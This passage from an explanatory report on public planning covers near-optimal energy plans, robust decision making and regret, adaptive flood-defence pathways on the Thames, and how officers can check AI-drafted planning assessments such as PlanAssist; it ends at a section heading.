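In the coastal region, the least-cost plan gives one point each to onshore wind and solar, so the next search returns the plan with the most offshore wind. Onshore wind then has two points and the others have one each, so the following search returns the plan with the least onshore wind. That plan uses all three technologies, so each gains a point. The differences between their scores stay the same, and the solver returns the same plan in every later round. It never finds the €530 million plan that halves onshore wind, which many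 boards might have liked best.

Real models have the same problem on a larger scale. Lombardi et al. (2023), in *What is redundant and what is not*, report that Hop, Skip and Jump covers the possible plans unevenly and misses clearly different technology mixes. They also describe the number of meaningful alternatives in a large model as practically infinite, so no method can list them all. A plan's absence from the results is therefore weak evidence that it is impossible or too expensive.

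### How much extra cost to allow

In the coastal region, the slack commits up to €51 million a year of other people's money, though it often looks like a technical setting. Planners justify it in two ways. One is that cost forecasts are too uncertain to show which of two plans is cheaper when they are within a few per cent of each other. The other is that people will pay more for things the formula leaves out. The first depends on the quality of the forecasts and the second on what the public wants, so they may justify different amounts of slack.

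The best-known evidence is Trutnevyte's *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (2016). She used an optimisation model to find the cheapest UK electricity system for 1990 to 2014, given historical demand and, where records existed, historical costs. She then priced the actual system in the same way. It cost 16% more than the optimum at a discount rate of 3.5%, and 12% more at 8%. When she varied the uncertain inputs 500 times for each rate, the gap ranged from 13% to 23% and from 9% to 17%, respectively. Most of the gap arose after 2004.

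Some of the extra cost paid for policy goals that the model left out. In the 1990s, companies rushed to build gas plants, whereas the model's solution had more coal and nuclear. Historians whom Trutnevyte cites attribute this mainly to a policy of bringing new companies into a market dominated by coal. The regulator supported that policy despite evidence that the new plants could cost more than those they replaced. After 2005, climate policy, which the model did not include, added renewables.

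Other parts of the gap arose from events that investors did not foresee. The model had perfect foresight, so it allowed for the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after 2008, while real investors knew about neither in advance. The 9% to 23% gap therefore mixes deliberate choices with forecasting errors. It is convincing evidence that countries do not follow least-cost paths, but a poor measure of what the British public would knowingly have paid for other aims. Trutnevyte suggests repeating the exercise with the costs that people expected at the time, which would better separate choices from errors. She also cautions against applying the result to countries that were not liberalising their electricity markets.

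Trutnevyte used the top of each range as the slack for a further search. With a slack of 23%, the model produced 500 alternatives in which the capacity of individual sources such as coal, gas and nuclear varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts. The sampling method favours extreme plans, so many of the alternatives cost exactly the maximum allowed, and the set represented cheaper alternatives poorly. She recommends using such sets to find the highest and lowest possible use of a technology, and says that only "sheer luck" would make one of the plans match what happens.

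There is less evidence on how much extra cost people would accept. Bergup and colleagues cite Trutnevyte for the claim that people generally accept up to 30% more. She relied on interviews in Switzerland, which she called the only existing evidence, but she did not fully trust them because people may say one thing and do another. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) reports that Fossas Tenas and others (2025) looked at actual energy systems and found that long-term transitions in European countries departed from the optimum by a median of more than 40%.

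A planning team can test several levels of slack and show the effect of each. It does not need a single correct level, and these figures do not establish one. In the coastal region, 4% slack is enough to halve onshore wind, 10% cuts it by more than two thirds, and 20% removes it altogether.

### Steering the search with people's favourites

No search can cover every design, so it makes sense to focus on the kinds people are likely to want. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2024) tests a way of doing this on a model of a carbon-neutral Portuguese energy system. People pick favourites from a first set of designs, software identifies what distinguishes those favourites from the rest, and a second search produces more designs like them.

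Both searches used SPORES, an MGA algorithm that looks for differences in where things are built as well as what is built. Two plans with the same amount of wind power can look identical in a national total and very different to a region that hosts most of the turbines. SPORES gives the solver this objective:

minimise a × Σ(w × x) ± b × X

Here x is the capacity of one technology in one place, and w is the penalty it has accumulated from appearing in earlier plans. X is the national capacity of one chosen technology. A plus sign pushes X down and a minus sign pushes it up. The weights a and b set how much each part counts. If b is zero, the solver searches only for plans that differ from earlier ones.

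The first search allowed 10% slack and produced 260 designs. Eighty came from searching for novelty alone. The other 180 came from pushing nine assets, including offshore wind, batteries and transmission, to high and low levels, with ten designs per asset at each level.

No real stakeholders took part. Lombardi and Pfenninger assumed five preferences, which they considered plausible after earlier interviews in Portugal:

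- low dependence on imported energy
- no heavy concentration of onshore wind farms in one region
- a slow rate of new construction
- little reliance on large projects that need central planning
- little use of hydrogen

For each preference, they took the 10% of designs that served it best and picked one at random as the "favourite". The software then compared the favourite's main assets with the average across all 260 designs. It treated assets at least 15% above average as wanted and those at least 15% below as unwanted. The favourite for spreading out wind farms, for example, had little onshore wind and a lot of offshore wind. The low-hydrogen favourite had few electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), as expected, but it also had many solar farms and a larger grid, which would have been hard to guess from the preference.

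The second search increased the wanted features and reduced the unwanted ones. It ran once for each of the five preferences and once for all five together, leaving out features that conflicted, and produced 270 designs. The share of designs matching a preference rose for four of the five. It rose most for preferences closely tied to a technology, such as hydrogen, and less for the spread of wind farms.

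Lombardi and Pfenninger measured the scope for compromise by scoring each design on all five preferences, weighted equally, and counting those within 25% of the best score as good compromises. These made up about 1% of the first set (roughly three designs) and about 18% of the second (nearly fifty). Even the good compromise with the least concentrated wind power in the first set put most of its onshore turbines in two regions. The least concentrated one in the second set spread a similar amount of onshore wind power far more evenly.

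Slow construction was the exception, because pushing technologies to high or low levels tends to produce systems with more equipment overall. Lowering the threshold from 15% to 10% recovered most of the loss but reduced the number of designs that avoided central planning. The choice of threshold therefore favours some preferences over others, and the method provides no basis for deciding which.

The experiment shows that the software can recover preferences that researchers planted, when it is scored on those same preferences. Real people's preferences would be harder to infer from the plans they choose. Suppose a resident of the coastal region picks the plan with the most solar only because it has no turbines off the beach. That plan also has 32% less onshore wind and more than twice as much solar as the average of the five plans in the table. The software would infer that the resident cares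 about all three features, and would search for plans with even less onshore wind, which the resident never asked for.

### What real participants chose

Vågerö and colleagues let residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic town on Svalbard that has shut its coal plant and now runs mainly on diesel, explore near-optimal energy plans. Over five days in March 2024, 126 people, about 5% of the population, designed an energy system on a screen in cafés, the library, the university centre and the grocery store. Five sliders set the investment in wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. When someone moved one slider, the software adjusted the range of the others so the system always met demand and never cost more than 125% above the minimum. The screen also showed prices, emissions, land use and other effects, based on 56,050 designs computed beforehand.

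Most participants put a lot of money into solar and hydrogen, which the least-cost plan barely used. When asked afterwards for their priorities, 69% named emissions, 49% vulnerability to disruption and 47% the price of electricity. People who named a priority did better on it, on average, than people who didn't, except for the price of heat. So the choices were not random, even though most sessions lasted only 5 to 20 minutes.

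The median design cost 91% more than the minimum, but when the researchers asked how much extra cost would be acceptable, the median answer was 15%. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that some residents may not have expected to pay, since Norway heavily subsidises the town, and that the total cost of a system means little to someone looking at sliders. All the participants also started from the same arbitrary design, which could have influenced their final designs. Neither figure is a sound basis for setting the slack. The researchers propose showing the cost as a household bill, which would better test what residents want.

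In a later study, Bergup and colleagues asked for preferences before searching for alternatives. They interviewed 16 people with a stake in the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, including managers, students, staff, the state agency that owns the buildings and a climate group. The interviews produced eleven measures, from investment cost to the number of lorry deliveries on campus. The search then targeted groups of technologies that raise each measure or keep it low. For example, the group that raises the number of deliveries consisted of a pellet boiler and a plant that burns biological waste.

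This gave 691 alternatives, using slack of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. They covered a much wider range than a search that varied one technology at a time on some measures, such as investment cost, staffing and the space needed on campus. On other measures, the simpler search did about as well. Because the method looked for plans that differed from each other, some searches that maximised capacity produced plans with equipment the campus would never use.

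Twelve of the 16 people returned for a second interview. Two of them answered jointly, so the researchers had eleven sets of preferences, which they used to rank the alternatives by multi-criteria decision analysis. The least-cost plan ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder. This is weak evidence against it, because the cheapest plan will rarely come first once other aims carry weight, and many of the plans scored close together. The finding that no plan was in everyone's top 10% is more useful. Stakeholders disagreed mainly over whether electricity or biomass should supply the remaining heat, and their disagreements did not follow their institutional roles.

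The stakeholders agreed on some parts of a plan. Only grid electricity was indispensable across all 691 alternatives, but in every stakeholder's top 10%, deep geothermal heat and waste heat from the data centre ran at full capacity. The university could therefore pursue those two while people continue to argue about the rest. The Bochum and Longyearbyen studies show what people prefer when they see alternatives. Neither study followed a decision through to adoption, so they don't show whether a public body would build something different as a result.

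### Plans outside the cost limit

A cost limit can exclude every plan that meets a constraint the analysts missed. In the town from the last section, the analysts did not know about the 200 MW pollution limit on the coal plant. Their cheapest plan cost €26,000, so 10% slack sets the cost limit at €28,600. Every plan within that limit takes at least 213 MW from coal, and the cheapest lawful plan costs €29,000. The board would receive a varied set of illegal plans, and the variety might make the board less suspicious than a single plan would.

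The remedy is to reverse the search for anything that people ask about. The coastal region's analysts can set onshore wind at zero and minimise cost, instead of fixing the cost and seeing how far onshore wind can fall. The cheapest plan without onshore wind costs €610 million, 19.6% above the minimum. Residents who want no turbines then learn what that would cost, whereas in an MGA run with 10% slack some onshore wind would have seemed unavoidable. The reversed search takes only one solver run per request, so a public body could offer it to objectors during a consultation.

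### Too many plans to compare

A set of 691 plans is too large for anyone to read. The energy model for the Bochum work came from an earlier participatory study by Esser and others (2025). Bergup and colleagues report that stakeholders in that study mainly helped make the model match the real system and did not guide the search, and that they found the large set of alternatives hard to interpret.

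Someone therefore has to shorten the list. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used clustering, which sorts similar plans into groups, and showed one representative from each of two groups beside the least-cost plan. One representative relied more on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and the other on electricity and carbon capture. Three plans are easy to discuss, but each representative is chosen to be typical of its group, so clustering can leave out an unusual plan that suits one district very well. Ranking by stated preferences, as in Bochum, keeps unusual plans but depends on who gave the preferences. The utility companies there took part in only the first of two rounds of interviews, so their preferences had no effect on the ranking.

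Sliders let people explore the alternatives themselves, so staff don't have to choose which plans to show. They suit a system with five main choices better than a national plan with hundreds. Most boards would probably do best with a handful of contrasting plans, a note on how staff chose them, and the right to request others. Without the note and that right, staff can narrow the decision as much as a single recommendation would.

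### Aims and options missing from the model

MGA varies only what the model contains. Several residents of Longyearbyen wanted options that had no slider, including a return to coal, nuclear power and lower consumption. The researchers had left out coal because of Norway's climate targets and nuclear because a reactor would be too large for the town. They had no such reason for leaving out lower consumption and agree that it would be worth adding. In Bochum, several stakeholders considered technical reliability important, but the model did not represent it, so it did not affect the rankings. More slack or a longer search would not have fixed either model's omissions.

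The set can also contain a good plan that nobody recognises. A search that pushed up investment in power lines might well return the energy region's Plan B, but without a figure for each district, it would look like a slightly more expensive plan with somewhat fewer outages. Someone has to re-score the alternatives on whatever the formula left out, as the researchers did with the Red River rules.

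Those added scores are proxies too. The vulnerability score on the Longyearbyen screen gave 50% of the weight to dependence on imports, 20% each to dependence on the weather and stored heat, and 10% to the system's complexity. The town's energy plan mentions all four, but the researchers chose the weights themselves. About half of the participants named vulnerability as a priority, and a resident who worries more about a long windless spell than about a delayed fuel ship would have been using a score that weights those risks the other way around. If a town uses the tool for a real decision, it should settle the weights with residents before anyone uses the sliders.

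## Testing a plan against different futures and revising it later

The near-optimal plans in the last section were all based on the same forecast of demand, prices and weather. A planning team can also keep one plan fixed and test it against different futures. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) gives a reason to do both, noting that modelling to generate alternatives does not "truly" explore structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the model's equations describe the real system.

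Planners speak of **deep uncertainty** when people cannot determine the right model, the right probabilities or the right way to value the outcomes. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2026) calls doubt about how to value outcomes "objective uncertainty". Methods for planning under deep uncertainty can therefore test for a misspecified objective, provided that someone varies the objective.

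### Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

**Robust decision making** is a procedure for testing plans under deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert and others demonstrated it in 2006 in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*. It has four steps, which a team repeats as often as it needs to:

1. Propose a plan.
2. Run the plan through many different futures in a simulator.
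3. Find the conditions that separate the futures where it fails from those where it succeeds.
4. Amend the plan to cope with those conditions, weigh the cost of the amendment against the protection it gives, and test again.

Suppose the river authority proposes a low flood wall for a town. Its analysts count the plan as a failure if flood damage averages more than £5m a year. They simulate 1,000 futures with different river flows, numbers of new homes and maintenance budgets, and the wall fails in 200 of them. They then use an algorithm to find a short rule that describes the failures, a step called scenario discovery. The rule is that the wall usually fails when peak flows rise by more than 20% and developers build more than 3,000 homes behind it.

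Of the 180 futures that fit this rule, 150 (83%) are failures, and these make up 75% of all the failures. The authority can now look for a wall that it could raise later, or ask the council to limit building. It could have missed the problem by changing one assumption at a time, because higher flows or new homes alone may not cause a failure.

The wall fails in 20% of the simulated futures, but this does not mean it has a 20% chance of failing. The analysts chose the futures to cover a wide range, and a different choice would have given a different percentage. Using only futures that fit the past does not narrow the range much. In an early application to carbon taxes and technology subsidies, Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 futures that all reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000. Their projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

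### Regret

Once the authority has several plans, it needs a way to compare them across futures. A plan's **regret** in a given future is how much less it achieves than the best available plan would have achieved in that future. Its maximum regret is its largest regret across all the futures considered.

The authority compares the low wall with a high wall and with an extendable wall, which is low but has foundations wide enough to support a higher one. It puts the chances of a small, moderate and large rise in peak flows at 50%, 30% and 20%. The table shows each plan's net benefit in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

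| Plan | Small rise | Moderate rise | Large rise | Expected benefit | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 60 (0) | 50 (0) | 0 (30) | 45.0 | 30 |
| Extendable wall | 50 (10) | 45 (5) | 20 (10) | 42.5 | 10 |
| High wall | 25 (35) | 28 (22) | 30 (0) | 26.9 | 35 |

The low wall has the highest expected benefit, but the extendable wall has by far the smallest maximum regret. Choosing the extendable wall means giving up £2.5m of expected benefit to avoid the risk of being £30m worse off than necessary. If the chance of a large rise were above about 29%, and the ratio between the other two chances stayed the same, the extendable wall would also have the higher expected benefit. The board therefore needs to judge only whether the chance of a large rise could plausibly be that high.

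The same calculation works for a disputed weight. In the invented energy region, Plan B costs €25 million a year more than Plan A and cuts unserved energy by 1,500 MWh. Suppose people disagree about whether a missing MWh should cost €5,000 or €40,000. At the low price, Plan B is €17.5 million worse than Plan A, and at the high price Plan A is €35 million worse than Plan B. Plan B has the smaller maximum regret, so the board could choose it without settling the price. (The range matters, though. With a top price of €25,000, Plan A would have the smaller maximum regret.)

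Climate economists have used regret in this way. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes how Iverson (2012) minimised the maximum regret of climate policies under different weights on environmental and growth objectives and different assumptions about warming and its damage. Iverson's method does not need a single agreed objective, but somebody still has to decide which objectives to include.

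### AI in the search for failures

Scenario discovery already uses algorithms, including standard machine-learning classification methods, to find patterns. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) applies such algorithms to green urban design and its effect on stress. More recently, researchers have used language models for an earlier step, building the model that the search will run on.

Pei and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant. The user describes a planning problem in ordinary language, and the language model identifies the possible actions, objectives and uncertainties, suggests how other stakeholders might see the problem, and writes a simulator in Python. Researchers check and correct the output at each step. The model produced acceptable results on two hypothetical problems after a few rounds of correction. One was about pollution in a lake and the other about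 a wind-power producer's bids in an electricity market.

The lake problem is a standard benchmark with public code, so the language model's training data may have included it. The researchers added the electricity problem partly for this reason. The results are encouraging for drafting a model, but they do not show that a language model can find failure conditions that planners would miss, because the workflow ends before the search for failures begins.

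*YUKTI* (2026) automates more of the comparison. It draws many sets of assumptions, recalculates every candidate decision under each set, and counts how often each decision remains feasible and no other feasible decision beats it on every aim. Some draws also change the model's structure, which *YUKTI* credits with helping its chosen decision work in a test world that the original model did not represent. Varying the structure addresses a weakness of ordinary scenario runs, in which an error in the equations affects every future.

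A failure condition that an AI proposes is more useful to an overseer than an assurance that the plan is robust, because the team can run the condition in the simulator and see whether the plan fails. The run may instead reveal a fault in the simulator, which is also useful. A single run can't confirm that the plan is robust, since the search may not have tried a future in which it fails.

### A robustness measure can also be misspecified

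Minimising maximum regret is an objective that someone chose, so it can be misspecified like any other. Another common rule is to choose the plan whose worst result is best. In the table above, that is the high wall, whose worst result is £25m. Expected benefit, maximum regret and the worst result therefore favour three different walls. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes the worst-result rule as often too conservative, and concludes that none of the methods it discusses for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique robust answer.

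Counting how often a plan comes out best can also undervalue a plan that is always close to the best. The extendable wall is never more than £10m behind the best plan, but it is not the best in any of the three futures, so *YUKTI*'s count would give it zero if net benefit were the only aim. With more aims it might score higher, because there might be no other wall that beats it on all of them.

Regret also depends on which plans are on the list, so anyone who can add a plan may be able to change which one is chosen. Suppose a developer proposes to leave the land undefended and build on it. This would bring a net benefit of £90m after a small rise and £10m after a moderate one, but a net loss of £60m after a large one. The plan has a maximum regret of £90m, so nobody trying to minimise maximum regret would choose it. But adding it to the list raises the extendable wall's regret after a small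 rise from £10m to £40m, and the low wall now has the smallest maximum regret, at £30m.

Testing more futures will not reveal a loss that the score omits in all of them. Suppose the extendable wall's wide foundations require the authority to clear a street of homes, and the residents' loss is worth £25m. Including that loss would raise the wall's maximum regret to £35m and make the low wall the better choice by this measure. A measure that sounds cautious can have the same problem. The "worst case" formula on the Red River produced rules that let floods overtop Hanoi's dikes.

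These objections are a reason to show the board the whole table, with the results in each future, instead of only the winning plan. The tests are still worth running, because the low wall's failure after a large rise is useful information whichever measure the board prefers.

### From failure conditions to signposts and triggers

Some failure conditions take decades to develop, so planners do not have to guard against all of them at once. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, set out a method for deciding what to do now and what to leave until later. Its main terms are:

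- A **tipping point** is the condition under which an action no longer meets the plan's objectives.
- A **signpost** is something that planners monitor to see whether the plan is still on course.
- A **trigger** is the value of a signpost at which a specified further action must begin.

Planners work out when each action might reach its tipping point in different futures, then map the possible sequences of actions and the points where they could switch from one to another. In the town, the authority could start with the extendable wall and monitor peak flows and new homes, the two conditions that scenario discovery identified. If both passed their triggers, it would raise the wall.

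The trigger for action has to come before the tipping point, because construction takes time. If annual flood damage must stay below £5m, is growing by £0.2m each year and will take five years of construction to reduce, the authority should act when damage reaches £4m.

Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. They first estimated that current policy would be enough for about 30 years. Later modelling suggested about 50 years if water shortages were acceptable once in ten years, and that the earlier pathways corresponded to a stricter standard of about once in a hundred years. The tipping point therefore depends on the standard planners set as well as on the climate. Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell when a policy has stopped working.

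They also warn that climate change may be hard to detect in extremes such as peak river flows, which vary a lot from year to year. Sea level, population and land use change more gradually, so they make better signposts. The IJsselmeer example was a simplified illustration that relied on expert judgement and earlier model results.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London has used a plan of this kind since 2012. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports that the estuary's defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property. The defences include the Thames Barrier, a set of gates across the river that close against very high tides. The agency reviews its indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

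One limit in the plan is an average of 50 Barrier closures a year. More closures would leave less time for maintenance and make the gates less reliable. Raising the walls upstream lets the agency leave the gates open on more high tides, so the higher walls must be ready by the time closures are likely to reach the limit. The agency closed the Barrier 50 times in the closure year 2013/14, but one such year does not breach a limit on the average. Closures exceeded ten in only two other years up to 2020, and the agency had found no statistically significant increase.

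The first full review nevertheless changed the plan. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the results:

| Decision or work | Original deadline | Revised deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the long-term option for the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
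| Have that option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that sea level had risen at about the rate the original plan expected. The agency's 2021 review indicated that the upstream work might have to come earlier because the agency was now using a higher projection of future sea level and a higher starting level for ordinary spring tides. The deadline therefore moved because of a calculation, before anyone had seen closures increase. Early triggers are meant to allow this, but the models behind them then need the same testing as the models behind the original plan. Brand and Haigh describe a newer tool that projects the minimum, average and maximum number of closures over many simulated futures, taking account of storm surges, tidal cycles and better forecasting.

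The review also found that the long-term options now differed much less in their costs and benefits. The original plan had favoured either upgrading the existing Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. The agency decided to keep all the options open until 2040, including flood storage and a barrier at another site. A planner who had committed to one of the two favourites in 2012 could not have done this.

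The Thames plan is good evidence that a public body can revise a long-term plan on a set schedule. It is weaker evidence that the revised plan is better than an unrevised one would have been, because nobody is running an unrevised plan for comparison.

### Monitoring what the objective left out

Planners who monitor only the quantities in the formula will not find out what it omits. The Thames review had ten indicators, including some that went well beyond flood risk, such as wildlife habitat, the social and cultural value of the riverside, and public attitudes to flooding.

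The review's findings on sea level, river flows and the condition of defences fed into the programme of upgrades. Its findings on habitat, social assets and public attitudes had less influence. The review put them in a separate group that would not directly affect the plan's recommendations but would affect how the agency carried them out. It had also cancelled its survey of public attitudes because of the pandemic. The habitat findings did inform the agency's strategy for replacing lost habitat. The agency later corrected its projection of lost intertidal habitat from 1,200 hectares to 598.

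The 2023 update also changed the aims. The agency wrote that it had originally focused on the benefits of managing tidal flood risk, and had since agreed with partners on a wider range of environmental, social and economic benefits. A regular review can therefore correct an objective as well as a forecast, though here the correction took about a decade.

Someone also has to be responsible for responding to an indicator. The Environment Agency aims to keep 98% of the estuary's fixed defences in their required condition. By 2021 the figure had fallen to 97.5%, from 98.6% at the previous review. The agency could prioritise repairs to its own substandard defences, but it maintains only 12% of the defences (39% by length). An 1879 act lets it repair other owners' defences in London and recover the cost. Outside that area, it has no express power to make owners maintain their defences.

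For the energy region, suppose the board adopts Plan B, with its second line to the mountain valley. The agency could turn its record of what the formula left out into a list like this:

| Outcome left out | Trigger | Who must act | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where outages fall | Valley's unserved energy averages over 400 MWh a year | The grid company proposes extra supply within six months | It can add batteries or local generators |
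| Outages longer than a day | One reaches homes with medical equipment | The health authority supplies backup power | It can change who gets batteries and priority |
| Effect of the line on the landscape | A survey before construction finds serious damage | The board changes the route or defends it in public | After construction, little except screening and compensation |

Effects that are harder to reverse need earlier checks, so the landscape trigger comes before construction. A later one would be almost useless, because authorities can't easily move a power line and may never recover a lost habitat or a demolished neighbourhood. By contrast, they can change the rules for operating a reservoir or a flood barrier fairly quickly, and they can change payments to residents.

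Planners can pay to keep more choices open. On the Thames, the plan safeguards land for future defences until 2035, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme*. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest building extra capacity into sluices and dams when they need replacing anyway. But flexibility has drawbacks. The extendable wall is worth £10m less than the low wall if flows rise only slightly, and owners of safeguarded land may be unable to use it as they wish.

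### The United Nations University proposal

*Employing Domain-Informed AI for Energy Planning and Decarbonization under Uncertainty*, a United Nations University policy brief from September 2026, recommends similar reviews for energy planning. It argues that planners rely too much on historical weather when they approve equipment that will last 15 to 20 years. Under its proposal, regulators would adopt frameworks based on adaptation pathways. They would regularly review changes in climate, society and technology, as well as the models that produce the projections, and then update their policies in smaller steps.

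The brief also recommends using "domain-informed AI" in official capacity planning, meaning algorithms that are tailored to a field such as energy and are easier to understand than language models and other deep learning systems. It proposes that regulators classify opaque deep learning models as severe operational hazards, and calls for strict transparency rules for the AI tools they approve.

The brief recommends these steps but does not report testing them. It describes domain-informed forecasts of renewable energy as already highly accurate, citing two papers that share an author with the brief. Even accurate forecasts would not show that regular reviews lead to better plans.

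Including the models in the reviews is sensible, because a regulator that updates only the weather data could keep using a faulty model for years. But the brief does not set an interval for the reviews or a threshold for action, and it does not list the objective among the things to review. A regulator could follow the recommendation closely, updating the climate data and improving the model every few years, without ever checking whether the model accounts for who loses power.

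## Checking AI-drafted planning assessments and reports

Most planning decisions concern projects much smaller than a flood barrier or a power system. England's 317 councils handle about 326,200 planning applications a year, according to *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system* (Maltby and Leow, 2026). In some councils, a language model now drafts the assessments of simpler applications. These drafts have no written formula behind them to inspect, so an officer has to check the text itself for incorrect claims and omissions.

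### A house extension in PlanAssist

Suppose a couple apply to build a two-storey extension at the back of their terraced house. The house is in a conservation area, where the council protects the character of the buildings. An old order protects an oak in the next garden, and the neighbour writes to say the extension would darken her kitchen.

Their council uses PlanAssist, which the government funds and which Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty are developing. Google DeepMind's Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, describe most of the steps. Maltby and Leow, who work for Faculty, and the Spanish news site OKdiario, in *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %*, add some details. The application would go through roughly these stages:

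1. The tool sorts the incoming applications and checks that the couple have sent every form and drawing the council needs.
2. It extracts the main facts about the site, points out gaps, looks up restrictions such as tree protection orders, and summarises the neighbour's letter.
3. It picks out the national and local policies that apply, gives a provisional view on whether the extension complies with each, and cites the passages it relied on. It then recommends approval, approval with conditions, or refusal.
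4. It drafts the report, including the reasons and any conditions.
5. A planning officer reviews the draft, edits it, and accepts or overrules the recommendation.

An error in the second stage can spread to every later stage. Many old restrictions exist only on paper maps and in scanned documents. Another government tool, Extract, turns these into digital data. In *Extract is here* (2026), the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) announced free access for every planning authority in England. Extract first takes dates, locations and decisions from the text and then traces boundaries on the map, according to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit*.

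If Extract drew the boundary of the tree order a few metres short, the oak would be missing from the data. A tool that relied on this data would not mention the policy on protected trees or propose a condition to protect the roots. Every sentence in the draft could be true, and the officer would see no sign of the gap. *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (Urbanist Architecture, 2026) warns more generally that a missing entry in digital records does not prove that no restriction exists.

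The official accounts disagree about how much judgement the tool should exercise. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) promises that officers will still balance competing considerations. But according to Dezeen, the contract award notice lists "evaluating planning balance" and decision reasoning among the processes to automate. A recommendation to approve the extension already implies that the couple's extra space outweighs the loss of light next door. The officer can reject that judgement, but starts with a draft that already contains it.

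### Results from the first three councils

The government announced the PlanAssist prototype in June 2026 under the name Augmented Planning Decisions. Planners in Barnet, Camden and Dorset had begun testing it in May. On 30 October the ministry extended the trial to twelve more councils: Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. They will join in three groups over a 12-month phase that uses live applications. In its June press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times as government accelerates push* (2026), the government had expected to add up to ten councils if the results were good. It hopes to offer PlanAssist to all of England by the end of 2027, and councils will be free to refuse it.

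The organisations behind the project report that, in its first phase, officers spent 58% less time on assessment tasks and approved more than 70% of the tool's reports without changes. OKdiario notes that neither announcement gives the number of cases, the method of measuring the time saved or the number of errors, and that nobody has published an independent evaluation. The 58% is also ambiguous, because the summary of *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) gives it as "up to 58%", while OKdiario reports that another paragraph calls it an average.

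The share of drafts approved unchanged depends on how carefully officers check them as well as on how accurate the drafts are. Suppose two councils each approve 70 of 100 drafts unchanged. In the first, 30 drafts contained a mistake and officers corrected all of them. In the second, 50 contained a mistake and officers corrected only 30, so 20 faulty reports went through. The share would rise if officers became careless, because they would correct fewer mistakes.

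### Four weeks as a target

The contract notice defines the project's objective as cutting processing time from eight weeks or more to about four, with near-instant decisions on straightforward applications in the long run. Decision time is a reasonable proxy for good service to residents up to a point, since a couple who wait two months for permission to build a simple extension gain nothing from the delay.

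The 58% is a saving in the officer's working time, not in the couple's wait, so it does not show that the target is within reach. If their application needs five hours of work, the tool saves 2.9 hours in a process that takes eight weeks. They get an earlier decision only if officers use the saved time to clear the queue. Neighbours also usually have 21 days to comment, which leaves about a week for everything else in a four-week process. A near-instant decision would come before most neighbours had replied, unless the clock started later.

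A speed target can also make the wait longer. Suppose the officer agrees that the extension would darken the kitchen and that a lower roof would solve the problem. Asking for new drawings would lead to a decision in week seven, but the officer could instead refuse permission in week four. If the couple then took two weeks to redraw the plans and the second decision took four weeks, they would get permission in week ten, three weeks later than if the officer had asked for new drawings. The council would have made two decisions on time instead of one late decision. It could detect this delay by measuring the time from the first application to the final outcome for the same house. Urbanist Architecture notes that the early results do not establish that PlanAssist leads to more refusals, so this is a risk to watch for.

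A loss of quality would show up in other measures, each of which has its own gaps.

| Measure | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions overturned on appeal | Refusals that an inspector thinks were wrong | Wrong approvals | The government collects them for all councils |
| Corrections to drafts | Faults that officers noticed | Faults that officers missed | Only the share of drafts approved unchanged |
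| Agreement between officers on the same case | Decisions that depend on who reads the draft | Errors that all the officers make | None published for PlanAssist |
| Objectors' points addressed | Objections that the draft lost or distorted | Problems that nobody raised | None published for PlanAssist |

Appeals are the best established of these measures, but they would probably not give much warning. In England, an applicant can appeal against a refusal but a neighbour cannot appeal against an approval, so a wrongly approved extension that darkens a neighbour's kitchen never appears in the figures. The government's quality measure also divides the number of overturned decisions by all decisions, and it treats 10% as the threshold for poor performance. If a council decided 1,000 applications, refused 100 and lost all 30 of the appeals that followed, its rate would be only 3%. The share of appeals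 that succeed would give a better warning, though it arrives months after the decision.

Consistency, which the ministry lists among the benefits for residents, also needs checking, because a tool could be perfectly consistent by recommending approval every time. Identical treatment can be wrong because, as Urbanist Architecture explains, the same design may be acceptable on one plot and harmful on the next if the windows face a different way. A useful test would give two officers the same application, then change one relevant fact, such as the position of the neighbour's window, and see whether the assessment changes.

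The easiest measure to start with is how many objections the reports answer. An officer could take 50 decided cases, list the points in the original letters, and count how many the final report answers. Unanswered objections are also the problem most easily missed when reports are judged by speed, because a report is quicker to write when it answers fewer points.

### Tools that do not recommend a decision

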